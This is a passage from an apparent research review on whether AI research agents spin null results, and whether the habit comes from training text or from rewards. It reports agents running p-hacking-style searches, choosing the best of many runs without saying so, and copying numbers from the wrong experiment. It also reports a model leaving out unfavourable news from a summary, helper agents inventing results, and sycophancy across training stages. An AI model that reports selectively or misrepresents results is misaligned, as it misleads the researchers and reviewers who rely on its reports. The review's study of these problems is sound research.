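If an agent's reward is based on its accuracy on a test set, the reward does not depend on how the agent describes that accuracy. The agent has a reason for specification search, but no direct reason to spin the result. Spin becomes useful when the score also depends on the report, for example when a judge reads the agent's summary to decide whether it has "improved on the baseline".

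Incomplete tests create a similar problem in programming. In their second experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. People's approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were hardly more correct, and people accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often. Some wrong programs passed every test the human evaluators had written. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, so these figures may overstate the effect of the tests.

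Outsiders often lack the records that would show how an agent reached its result. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released execution traces or the seeds that fix the random choices in a run. Without such records, a reviewer cannot tell whether the reported run was the only one or the best of fifty. The developers can keep every log, so they choose whether the reward accounts for failed runs.

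### What developers have reported

The clearest public case of a reward producing flattery is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses it as an example of over-optimisation and describes the model endorsing a user's apparent claim to be God. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI blamed such regressions on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. This supports the first step of the reward account, that pleasing users can distort a model's answers, but it doesn't show that rewards lead models to misdescribe data.

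OpenAI later reported that it had changed GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy. Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 still showed substantial sycophancy on a separate benchmark when users asked it for personal advice.

*claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about Anthropic's safety report, describes a case closer to the reporting of results. In a test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to summarise search results about AI interpretability research, which included a former researcher's remark that "the safety mission is dead". The model left out the bad news and wrote that the field had been "progressing in some interesting ways". Anthropic's analysis suggested that the model had internally represented the omission as concealment or deception.

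This resembles spin because the model had access to the unfavourable information. A single example cannot show how often this happens, and this one does not show that a reward caused it. The model could also have learned from ordinary conversation that people soften bad news.

Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that the model showed "large reductions in the rate of important omissions" compared with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The comparison is the developer's own, but it suggests that overclaiming is not an inevitable result of post-training.

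Researchers who find sycophancy in a finished model often infer that human feedback caused it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied multi-turn conversations, argues that this explanation fits its data well but acknowledges that it could not examine the models' internals. A habit learned from the training text or from the conversation so far might also fit the data.

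### When a reward favours candour

A scorer that checks reports against the data can make spin a losing strategy. Suppose that a spun report gains 0.6 points when the reviewer misses the spin and loses 3 points when the reviewer catches it. If the chance of being caught is d for every spun report, the expected gain is

$$0.6(1-d) - 3d = 0.6 - 3.6d .$$

Spin lowers the average reward once d, the chance that the reviewer catches it, exceeds about 17%. If a reviewer caught spin 42% of the time, the rate at which GPT-5.5 caught some numerical errors, a spun report would score 0.9 points lower on average than a plain one. Training would then reduce positive framing, even if the model had learned it from the literature. But if some wordings are harder to catch than others, training could still favour those.

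A developer can measure whether a given reward favours good news. Shapira and colleagues' method would also work for research reports. The developer would write many plain and many spun reports of the same null result, score them all, and compare the scores. For an automated reviewer, the comparison also has to allow for random variation between reviews. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), which tests whether papers lose marks for disclosing that AI helped to write them, does this by reviewing each version twice and checking how many accepted papers would be rejected on a second review of the unchanged paper. Without that control, ordinary disagreement between two reviews could be mistaken for a penalty for disclosure.

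## What AI research agents report when there is no effect to find

An AI research agent chooses its own analysis before it writes, so a favourable report can come from selecting a favourable result, describing a result too favourably, or both. Simulated data make these easier to separate because the experimenter knows that the data contain no effect, and can count how often an agent reports one and how often it warns the reader.

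### One compelling finding

Gunsilius and colleagues created 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment-support programme. Each dataset had 2,000 participants at four sites, with half the participants at each site randomly assigned to the programme. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, which included earnings, debt and psychological distress and were measured after six and twelve months. A codebook specified ordinary regression, but the agent could choose which outcome and follow-up to analyse, which participants to include and which control variables to use.

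According to the request, the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", which gave the agent a reason to find something. The agent also had to explore the data, explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result | Of those, no reason for doubt in the opening | Of those, opening said the finding fails | Significant lead and no reason for doubt, as a share of all reports |
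|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% | 1% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 70% | 18% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% | 65% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 54% | 19% |

The last column, which multiplies the first two, comes closest to measuring positive-result framing. GPT-6.1-Sol judged the columns on wording from the first 800 characters of each report, with the statistics hidden. Calling a finding exploratory did not count as a reason for doubt. GPT-6.1-Sol also judged its own reports, so the comparison between agents is not fully independent.

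The false positives came from choosing among analyses, since each analysis was sound by itself. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that Luna had written for similar datasets and ran them on fresh data without effects. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about what a valid test should give.

Nine outcomes at two follow-ups make 18 basic comparisons. If these were independent, at least one would be significant in 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%, of datasets. Opus led with a significant finding in 54% of datasets, which is close to that rate, but in those reports it said it had run a median of 378 tests. With that many tests, it probably also saw significant results in many of the datasets where it led with something else.

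The two Claude agents often searched until they had a significant result and then told the reader not to believe it. In more than half of their reports that led with a significant result, they wrote in the opening that the finding failed, for example because it did not survive a correction for the number of tests. Despite these warnings, they still returned the uncorrected p-value as their main result, which would mislead anyone who collected only the p-values. Because the openings disclaimed many of these findings, the 54% overstates how often Opus wrote up a null result as a success. GPT-6.1-Sol wrote up null results as successes much more often, although it applied a correction somewhere in every report that led with a significant result.

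Luna behaved the same way with data from real studies. Gunsilius and colleagues took three published experiments and either shuffled who had received the treatment or invented a treatment that nobody had received. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of the 102 resulting datasets.

These results somewhat favor the reward account, and in particular the task as the source of the pressure, because the request was for something the data could not honestly provide. They do not establish that the request was the cause, since there was no neutral request for comparison. A finding "to motivate its next study" also resembles part of a grant application, so the request may have led the agents to follow the conventions of that genre. The large differences between agents are harder to explain by publication bias alone, unless their developers trained them on very different scientific texts.

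### Replaying the agent

The usual correction for multiple tests makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. It requires a list of tests fixed before anyone sees the data, which an exploring agent does not have. In one analysis of real data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70 to correct for them. On random parts of the same data, it counted between 6 and 194.

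Gunsilius and colleagues instead measure how strongly an agent's choice depends on the result, using the fact that an agent, unlike a human researcher, can start again with no memory of what it did:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports a p-value and saves its chosen analysis as a program.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the saved program on each. This sorts the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at least as small as the reported one, and unfavourable ones.
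3. A fresh copy of the agent receives each subsample with the original request and chooses its own analysis.
4. The researcher counts how often the fresh copies choose the original analysis again in each group.

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, the result did not influence the choice. If it chooses the analysis more often in the favourable group, the reported p-value is too small. With u as the reported p-value, a₁ as the share of favourable subsamples where the agent repeats its choice and a₀ as the share of unfavourable ones, the corrected value is

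$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0} .$$

When there is no effect, a fraction u of datasets would give a p-value of u or less. The numerator is therefore the probability that a dataset gives a p-value at least this small and the agent chooses to report this analysis. The denominator is the probability that the agent chooses to report it, whatever the p-value. Their ratio is the probability of a p-value this small among datasets where the agent would report this analysis.

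In one application, Luna reported p = 0.0252. It repeated its analysis in 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones, which gives a corrected p-value of about 0.043. The selection multiplier is the ratio of the corrected value to the reported one, here 1.72. In the simulated trials, the median multiplier was 19, because Luna hardly ever returned to an analysis that had stopped being significant.

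Agents notice oddities in subsamples, so Gunsilius and colleagues avoided duplicating participants. They also updated the sample size in the codebook after finding that agents spent time trying to explain why it didn't match the subsample.

With 640 replays per analysis, the correction reduced Luna's false positive rate in the simulated trials from 98% to 5.1%. In the data from real experiments, 240 replays reduced it from 97% to 5.9%. The correction also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect in 79% of datasets and the replay test in about 50%. For a rise of 9.6 points, the detection rates were 99% and 88%.

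In 19 of 99 simulated trials, no replay chose the original analysis again, so the method gave no estimate and treated the finding as not significant. The method also assumes that the agent accurately describes the analysis it ran. This is a problem when the agent is suspected of misreporting, although a stronger model can check the descriptions.

The correction adjusts the p-value but not the text, so an agent could receive a corrected value of 0.30 and still write that the programme shows promise.

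### Mixed results on real data

The p-value of 0.0252 came from a classic minimum-wage dataset. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. Pennsylvania did not raise its minimum wage. Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents to lead with the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses the agents could justify.

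All three GPT agents selected analyses based on their results, with multipliers of 1.72 for Luna, 1.79 for GPT-6.1-Terra and 1.98 for GPT-6.1-Sol. Luna could count employees in several reasonable ways, and it chose each of the four main methods at least twice as often when that method gave the most significant result as when it did not. A reviewing model still judged 98.5% of Luna's analyses methodologically sound, so this kind of selection can pass review.

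Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00, so its choice did not depend on the result. In 97% of its replays, it openly declined to lead with the most statistically compelling finding. But it led with a significant result in 74% of the simulated trials, possibly because the minimum-wage request explicitly asked for selection by significance, which a model can recognise as bad practice, while the request in the simulated trials asked only for a compelling and defensible finding.

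Sonnet may also have remembered the original study, which it named in 19% of replays. When Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data, it still named the study in 11% of replays, and its multiplier was 1.01. Memory is a concern in any test based on published results. For *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions on four published null or near-null results, with neutral and directional framings and several kinds of pressure. An agent that remembers a published null could repeat it whatever the request, so unchanged estimates in such a test are weaker evidence than changed ones. Estimates that changed with the request would favour the reward account, because the training text is the same in every session.

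A second application used survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries. A fictional team that supported more open immigration asked whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, and again asked the agent to lead with the most compelling finding. Luna tested six measures of support, found that all six had a negative association with immigration, and led with the clearest, although the team would have preferred the opposite result.

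In replays, Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. This showed that its choice depended on the results, although its log described running the other regressions as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision". Correcting for this selection raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, which is still below 0.05, so an agent can select on results and have a finding that survives the correction.

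The team's politics made little difference. On the full data, 13 of 20 runs for the pro-immigration team led with this analysis, as did 11 of 20 for an anti-immigration team. Older models may be easier to steer. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment by Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), who had told agents to adopt a political persona. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant results that matched their persona. No agents using Sonnet 5.5 or Luna did so.

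The immigration results count against the version of the reward account in which an agent flatters the user's opinions, because Luna preferred significant results whether or not the user would welcome them. It could have learned that preference from a literature full of significant findings, or it could have been following the request for a compelling finding. Every version of the request asked for one, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

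### When the verdict changes and the estimates do not

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same immigration question but examined the analysis and the verdict separately. The analysis includes choices like how to measure immigration and which countries to compare. The verdict is the step from the estimates to a conclusion. For example, an agent might call the hypothesis supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant.

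Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT 5.5 each ran 20 times on data that human teams had already analysed. When the request was neutral, the agents' estimates were broadly similar to the human teams' estimates. Claude Code ran far more statistical models (1,058), and about three quarters of its estimates had a 95% interval that included zero. It concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy in 10% of runs.

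Alizadeh and colleagues then changed the request in two ways. Giving the agents the views of an anti-immigration researcher changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. An explicit instruction to look for results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts supporting it from 10% to 90%, while the distribution of its estimates stayed essentially the same. The agent had left out the rule for drawing a conclusion from its estimates, rather than adopting a looser one.

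The agent could run the same 50 regressions under both requests and base each conclusion on the five that suited the user. The distribution of all 50 estimates would look the same either way, so specification search may still be part of why its conclusions changed.

The jump from 10% to 90% is good evidence for the version of the reward account in which the task itself calls for good news. The model and its training text were the same under both requests, and an instruction to find supporting results does not specify a genre of writing. But because the instruction was explicit, the experiment shows that the agent would comply with it, and is weaker evidence of what the agent would do for a user who only hoped for a positive result.

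Training on the literature could still have made compliance easier. Among the 73 human teams who originally analysed these data, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions. A model trained on many papers whose conclusions are this loosely tied to their results may be more likely to leave out the rule.

Under the neutral request, agents claimed support only 10% of the time. This counts against a strong corpus account, in which they would claim support by habit. But the agents could search the web, and an earlier published study of the question had reported a null result, so some of their restraint may have come from knowing that result.

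### Agents that gave up the better story

The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had a strong reason to claim success. Each received the central question of an unpublished machine-learning paper, six days, $3,000 of model credits, and computing time for experiments. They had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference, and they knew that they would be graded on a conference review form. The researchers who wrote the two original papers graded the submissions and rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

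Before the experiments, 7 of 11 collaborators surveyed expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick its results, and 4 expected it to misreport or lie about whether an experiment had succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues then read the logs and code of the two agents, which both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and found no sign that either had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. Both agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results.

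One agent studied the personas that language models adopt. It had planned to show that trained traits carry over to behaviour outside the training, but dropped the claim after an early test found no such effect. It later tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the results overturned its paper's new main claim. A second agent looked for a way to detect when the data given to a model had changed. A replication briefly seemed to reverse its negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

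The agents overstated their negative results. The second agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the submission, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Like the models' error with the underpowered null in Balani and Panda's experiment, this is an overclaim but not positive-result framing.

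The set-up may partly explain the agents' candour. They had to produce a paper, and a negative one was the easiest to finish. An AI reviewer also rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Five times, a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent caught all five, but it had been instructed to check the helpers' work.

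The two agents handled reviews less evenly. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

This evidence is hard to reconcile with a strong form of either account. None of the machine-learning abstracts that McGreivy and Hakim sampled reported only negative results, so an agent that copied such papers should have presented a success, as should an agent that simply pursued acceptance. A milder reward account, in which critical reviewers and honesty training discourage overclaiming, fits better.

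Two research questions are too few to show how often agents behave this way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered its hypotheses and also reported a negative finding. But in Trehan and Chopra's four attempts at automated research, the agents kept announcing success as their projects failed.

### Selected runs and misplaced numbers

Some reports overstate results because the agent chose the best of several runs or copied a number from the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) describes an example of the first kind from InnovationEval, a case study by Owen (2026). Agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed that they knew they were selecting results this way. Little of the claimed improvement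 remained without the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

Choosing the best run can make chance variation look like an improvement. If a method's accuracy is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 0.77 points above the method's true accuracy. That is more than twice the 0.3-point lead in the image-sorting example.

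InnovationEval supports the reward explanation for why the agents selected runs, because they submitted the ones that scored highest. Either reward or training on the scientific literature could explain why they didn't disclose the selection. An agent gains from not mentioning the discarded runs, but if published papers leave out such runs, a model trained on them would learn to do the same.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied numbers that lacked proper support, using a public benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. A language model acting as judge had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on integrity. This low pass rate does not necessarily indicate widespread fabrication. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke the verdicts down by criterion, most failures concerned mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. The criteria for overt cheating, such as hard-coded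 values or leaked test data, almost never applied.

They then traced 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. In the image-sorting example, the agent might report 74% accuracy for the main test when that figure came from a trial on easier images. A search for 74% in its files would still find the number. In the benchmark, such a search would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

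Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether the text around a number identifies the right source. People judged 78 of the 85 claims it certified to be traceable. It certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a failed check is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove an error. The benchmark's pass rate is also uncertain, because a second AI judge passed twice as many submissions as the first in a sample of 30.

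Misattribution alone does not support one account over the other, because a careless agent could copy the wrong number without preferring good news. The four-in-five figure counts wrong numbers whether they made a result look better or worse. To test for positive-result framing, a researcher could compare each misattributed number with the correct one. Careless copying should produce errors in both directions, in proportion to the better and worse numbers available in the files. If errors that made results look better were clearly more common than that, the agents would have been selecting favourable numbers.

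## Experiments that separate the corpus from the reward

A base model has never received a reward for its answers, so if it already frames null results positively, that supports the corpus account. If only the post-trained version does this, the cause is more likely something in post-training. Researchers have compared base and post-trained models on probability forecasts, word choice and sycophancy, but not on how they write up null results, so the existing evidence is indirect.

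### Forecasts before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave models 60 short scenarios, such as whether someone will pass an exam. The models estimated the chance of success and, in a separate prompt, the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%, and the score measures the mismatch:

$$\text{Skew} = P_{\text{success}} - (100 - P_{\text{failure}}) .$$

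Suppose a model gives a new company a 60% chance of success and a 55% chance of failure. The failure answer implies a 45% chance of success, so the Skew is 60 − 45 = +15. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism.

They compared eleven base models with their post-trained versions:

| Family | Pairs | Base models | Post-trained models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
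| Qwen | 5 | −12.4 to +16.1 | −21.4 to +9.0 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | −33.7 to +1.9 | +7.3 to +21.9 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training shifted this score towards pessimism in all five Qwen pairs and towards optimism in all four Llama pairs. The base models' scores ranged from −33.7 to +16.1, so pre-training had not given them a shared tendency. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the direction of the bias, although the score changed sign in only six of the eleven pairs.

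More fundamentally, the score treats the success and failure answers the same way. It equals their sum minus 100, so swapping them leaves it unchanged. In the example, the 55% chance of failure is 15 points higher than the success answer implies, which could equally count as pessimism. A model that gives a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure scores −15, although it expects success. A positive Skew therefore shows that a model gives high numbers to whichever outcome the prompt names.

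Averaging the stated chance of success with the chance implied by the failure answer would cancel that habit. GPT-5.4-mini's answers averaged 57.3% for success and 55.8% for failure. The failure answer implies a 44.2% chance of success, so the combined estimate is about 51%, compared with about 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models are less than four points apart on this measure but 21 points apart on Skew. Neither figure measures whether a model is too optimistic, because the scenarios have no known outcomes.

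Cho and Koshiyama also had to discard many unreadable answers from the base models, keeping only about 60% from the two largest Llama base models and 11% from the Mistral base model. The opposite shifts in Qwen and Llama are still good evidence that post-training changes how models answer probability questions. But the scenarios are everyday situations with no results to report, so they do not show how a model would describe a finished experiment.

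### Why models write "delve"

Studies of word choice are more relevant here because they use scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million PubMed abstracts for words whose use had jumped since 2020 without an obvious reason. They kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than human authors did. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words by 2024, and "surpassing" from 1.37 to 10.50.

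Juzek and Ward then checked PubMed and arXiv abstracts, news and Wikipedia, which probably resemble ChatGPT's training data. The 21 words were far more common in ChatGPT's output than in any of these texts. They also found no regional variety of English in which the words were especially common. These results count against simple copying, though ChatGPT could still have learned the words from texts outside these collections.

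They also measured how unpredictable texts were to Llama 2 before and after post-training. Human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten versions were almost equally unpredictable to the base model (1.616 and 1.633), but ChatGPT's versions were more predictable to the post-trained model (0.886, compared with 1.051 for the human ones). Some part of post-training had moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style, although the measure covers the whole text and not just the 21 words.

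Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 to a base and a post-trained version of Llama 3.2 and had both continue the text. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times in the post-trained model's. Of the 814 words that the post-trained model used significantly more often than the base model, 813 were also more common in its continuations than in the real second halves.

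To test whether human feedback could explain the difference, the researchers recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts with many or few of these words. In the 4,039 ratings the researchers kept, people preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. In log-odds, that is a reward difference of only about 0.10. But by the formula for how a reward adds to a starting tendency, with a drift penalty of β = 0.1, that difference would be enough to raise a 10% chance of producing the preferred version to about 23%.

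The ratings do not explain every word's increase. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", which had increased more than any other word, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time. An earlier rating study by the same researchers was inconclusive, and "delve" in the first sentence apparently put participants off. The post-trained Llama model had learned from example answers as well as human preferences, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

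In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a similar change across scientific abstracts, news, fiction, essays and opinion pieces. They gave base and post-trained models the same human-written openings and kept continuations of similar length. Their best AI detector flagged 9.2% of texts from the base models and 98.5% from the post-trained models. The post-trained models' texts also shared shorter word sequences with a large collection of older human writing than the base models' texts did.

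The corpus therefore explains vocabulary and style poorly. This makes the reward a more plausible explanation for framing too, but only by analogy. Using the word "nuanced" does not make a result look better than it is, and a model can learn from papers to present null results as successes while using words that those papers rarely contain. Researchers could test framing directly with the continuation method by giving models the methods and results of real null studies and comparing the conclusions.

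### Sycophancy in base models

Tests of sycophancy in models at successive stages of post-training suggest a different conclusion. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers. In preference training, they use pairs of answers to train it to favour the better one. Some then add reinforcement learning with rewards from a program that checks answers.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage. Their tests covered giving up a correct answer when the user objects, agreeing with the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives the range across the three models:

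| Type of sycophancy | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% | 43–68% |
| Agreeing with an opinion (50% is neutral) | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% | 92–94% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% | 74–87% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions during the final stage of reinforcement learning. The rewards in that stage came from automatic checks, not from people who liked agreeable answers.

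These results weaken the common view that human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy, but they do not rule out rewards as a cause. Developers often use models that have already been through preference training to write the example answers for fine-tuning. A small open model could therefore copy sycophancy that a larger model learned from a reward. Yang and colleagues could not test this because the larger models' training records are not public.

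Earlier tests of base models gave conflicting results. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, describe work in which large base models agreed with users' opinions and a later test in which OpenAI's base models hardly did. They argue that part of the conflict comes from counting changed answers, because the count depends on both how strongly a user's claim influences the model and how sure the model was of its answer beforehand.

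Yao and colleagues measured a model's initial preference for its own answer separately from the effect of a claim supporting a wrong one. In 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five model lines, they recorded the log-odds of the model's answer against the wrong answer, with and without the claim in the prompt. Two models can be equally influenced by a claim and still change their answers at different rates, because their initial preferences differ. For example, a claim that reduces the correct answer's lead by 2 would overturn a lead of 1.5 but not a lead of 3.

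Every base model shifted its answers towards claims in the prompt, and shifted them further when the claims were attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when the user simply objected after the model had answered, the base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model changed its answer more often than its base model did. A prompt containing "we expect the new method to win" is closer to the first situation. A base model might therefore favour the result the user hopes for when writing a report, even though it was never rewarded for pleasing users.

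Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found more sycophancy before post-training than Yao and colleagues did. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines on short moral dilemmas and wrote the model's first answer themselves. A model may defend its own answer more firmly than a supplied one, which could explain part of the difference between the studies. In most lines, sycophancy was present before post-training, and later training increased it in some and reduced it in others.

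In OLMo-3 7B, sycophancy rose suddenly during mid-training, a late part of pre-training in which the developers had added instruction data. Just before mid-training, an opposing opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to abandon the planted answer than a neutral remark did. After 2,000 steps of mid-training, the difference was 59 points. A "base model" may therefore have learned from texts that resemble an assistant's answers, so an experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of the scientific literature should also test a checkpoint from before mid-training.

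Models built from the same base also differ in ways that average scores don't show. Huang and Cai tried to predict the dilemmas on which the final Tülu-3 8B model would give in to pressure most. After they accounted for answers given without pressure, predicting from the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error. Predicting from a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. If framing works similarly, two models could spin null results equally often but in different fields or types of study, and an overall rate would not show that.

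*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that one model gave more sycophantic feedback and answers as reinforcement learning continued, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend. Shapira and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the effect can vary: preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the base model's highest-scoring outputs. The same reward could then increase spin in one base model and reduce it in another, depending on what each had learned from its corpus.

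### Changing the corpus and tracing outputs to it

Comparing training stages shows when a habit appears, but not which texts caused it. Changing the corpus tests this more directly. An experimenter could train two copies of a base model further on reports of the same null studies, one copy on plainly worded reports and the other on reports spun to sound positive. If the two sets of reports matched in topic, length and results, and the copies then described new null results differently, the wording would be the cause.

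The 30 pairs of cancer abstracts that Boutron and colleagues wrote could serve as examples of such material, but they are far too few for training. A model could write thousands more, but people would need to check that the plain versions were free of spin. Training one copy only on spun reports would show that a model can learn spin from papers, but not that it would learn it from the mixture in ordinary training text.

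Existing work on further training provides only suggestive evidence. Igoe and colleagues changed a model's forecasts through further training, but they rewarded accuracy, so their study is a poor test of what training on text alone would do. The medical models that Yun and colleagues tested were no better than general models at recognising spin, but the two groups differed in many ways besides medical training, and the study did not ask them to write up a null result.

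Tracing works in the opposite direction, from a model's behaviour back to its training data. The simplest method is to search the corpus for phrases the model has produced. A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase there, but "outperforms a strong baseline" probably appears in so many papers that finding it would reveal little about why the model used it after a null result.

Yang and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for 450 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer agreed with the user and the other disagreed. They took the average difference in activations as a "direction" for sycophancy. Pushing the activations along this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic but had almost no effect on OLMo 3. The team then measured how strongly the training data from each stage activated this direction.

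In all three model families, the four datasets that most activated the sycophancy direction came from supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data contained 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference data. Within the preference data, however, the answers that training favoured activated the direction more than the rejected ones, so preference training still pushed towards sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets contained many cheerful words, such as "pleased" and "glad", which suggests that the direction partly reflects a positive tone. Yang and colleagues say that these scores do not prove which data caused the sycophancy.

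*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses activations to connect training data with behaviour in OLMo models. In OLMo 3, it identified a group of prompts that used role-play to get harmful answers. The model gave such answers 39.3% of the time after fine-tuning and 70.0% after preference training. The method can therefore identify a specific behaviour that one training stage strengthened.

None of these tracing studies examined scientific claims or overclaiming. Researchers could adapt the activation method by replacing the agreeing and disagreeing answers with spun and plain accounts of the same null result. They could then check whether published abstracts or fine-tuning examples activate the resulting "spin direction" more strongly, and retrain a model without the documents that activate it most to see whether the model spins results less.

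### A decisive experiment

To separate the two accounts, an experimenter would have to vary the corpus habits and the reward in the same model while keeping the results fixed. Olmo 3 is a suitable model because its developers have released its training data and a checkpoint from each stage. The experiment could work as follows:

1. The experimenter creates several hundred tables of null results from studies large enough to rule out an important effect, so that a plain conclusion is clearly correct.
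2. The base model and the later checkpoints all receive the same text: a title, a description of the methods, the results, and the heading "Abstract".
3. Half of the prompts describe a standard article and half a registered report. Within each half, some show a clear table and others bury the same numbers in a long log.
4. The experimenter trains further copies of one checkpoint with different rewards. One reward favours clear successes, another favours conclusions that match the data, and a third depends only on correct formatting.
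5. Judges who do not know which model wrote a report classify it as plain, too positive, too negative or unreadable.

Strong versions of the two accounts make different predictions:

| Comparison | Corpus account | Reward account |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, clear table, standard article | Positive framing is common | Most reports are plain |
| Post-trained model instead of base model | Little change, or more of whichever framing the base model preferred | More positive framing, even if the base model preferred plain wording |
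| Registered report instead of standard article | Less positive framing, even in the base model | Little change |
| Long log instead of clear table | More positive framing in the base model | Little change in the base model |
| Reward for successes instead of formatting | Little change | More positive framing |
| Reward for accuracy instead of formatting | Little change | Less positive framing |

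Comparing genres and levels of clarity also helps to distinguish the ways the corpus could cause spin. If the base model spins results from clear tables in both genres, the likely source is papers that put a positive spin on null results. Spin only in standard articles would point to the habits of that genre, and spin only with long logs would point to unclear results as the cause.

Any strong enough reward could change a model's framing, whatever originally taught it that framing. The last two rows therefore show how easily a reward can create or remove the habit, not whether the rewards developers used did so. Testing that would require a developer's own reward model or preference data. Preference training in the Think version of Olmo 3 would be a weak test, because *Olmo 3* (2025) describes answer pairs chosen for a clear difference in capability, not for how much people liked them.

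Post-training could also increase positive framing by strengthening an existing preference, as lowering the temperature does. This only favours the more common option, so a rise from less than half of outputs to more than half would be better evidence that the cause was the reward or spin in the fine-tuning examples. Using fine-tuning examples written entirely by people could help to separate those two causes.

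The number of reports depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number in each group is

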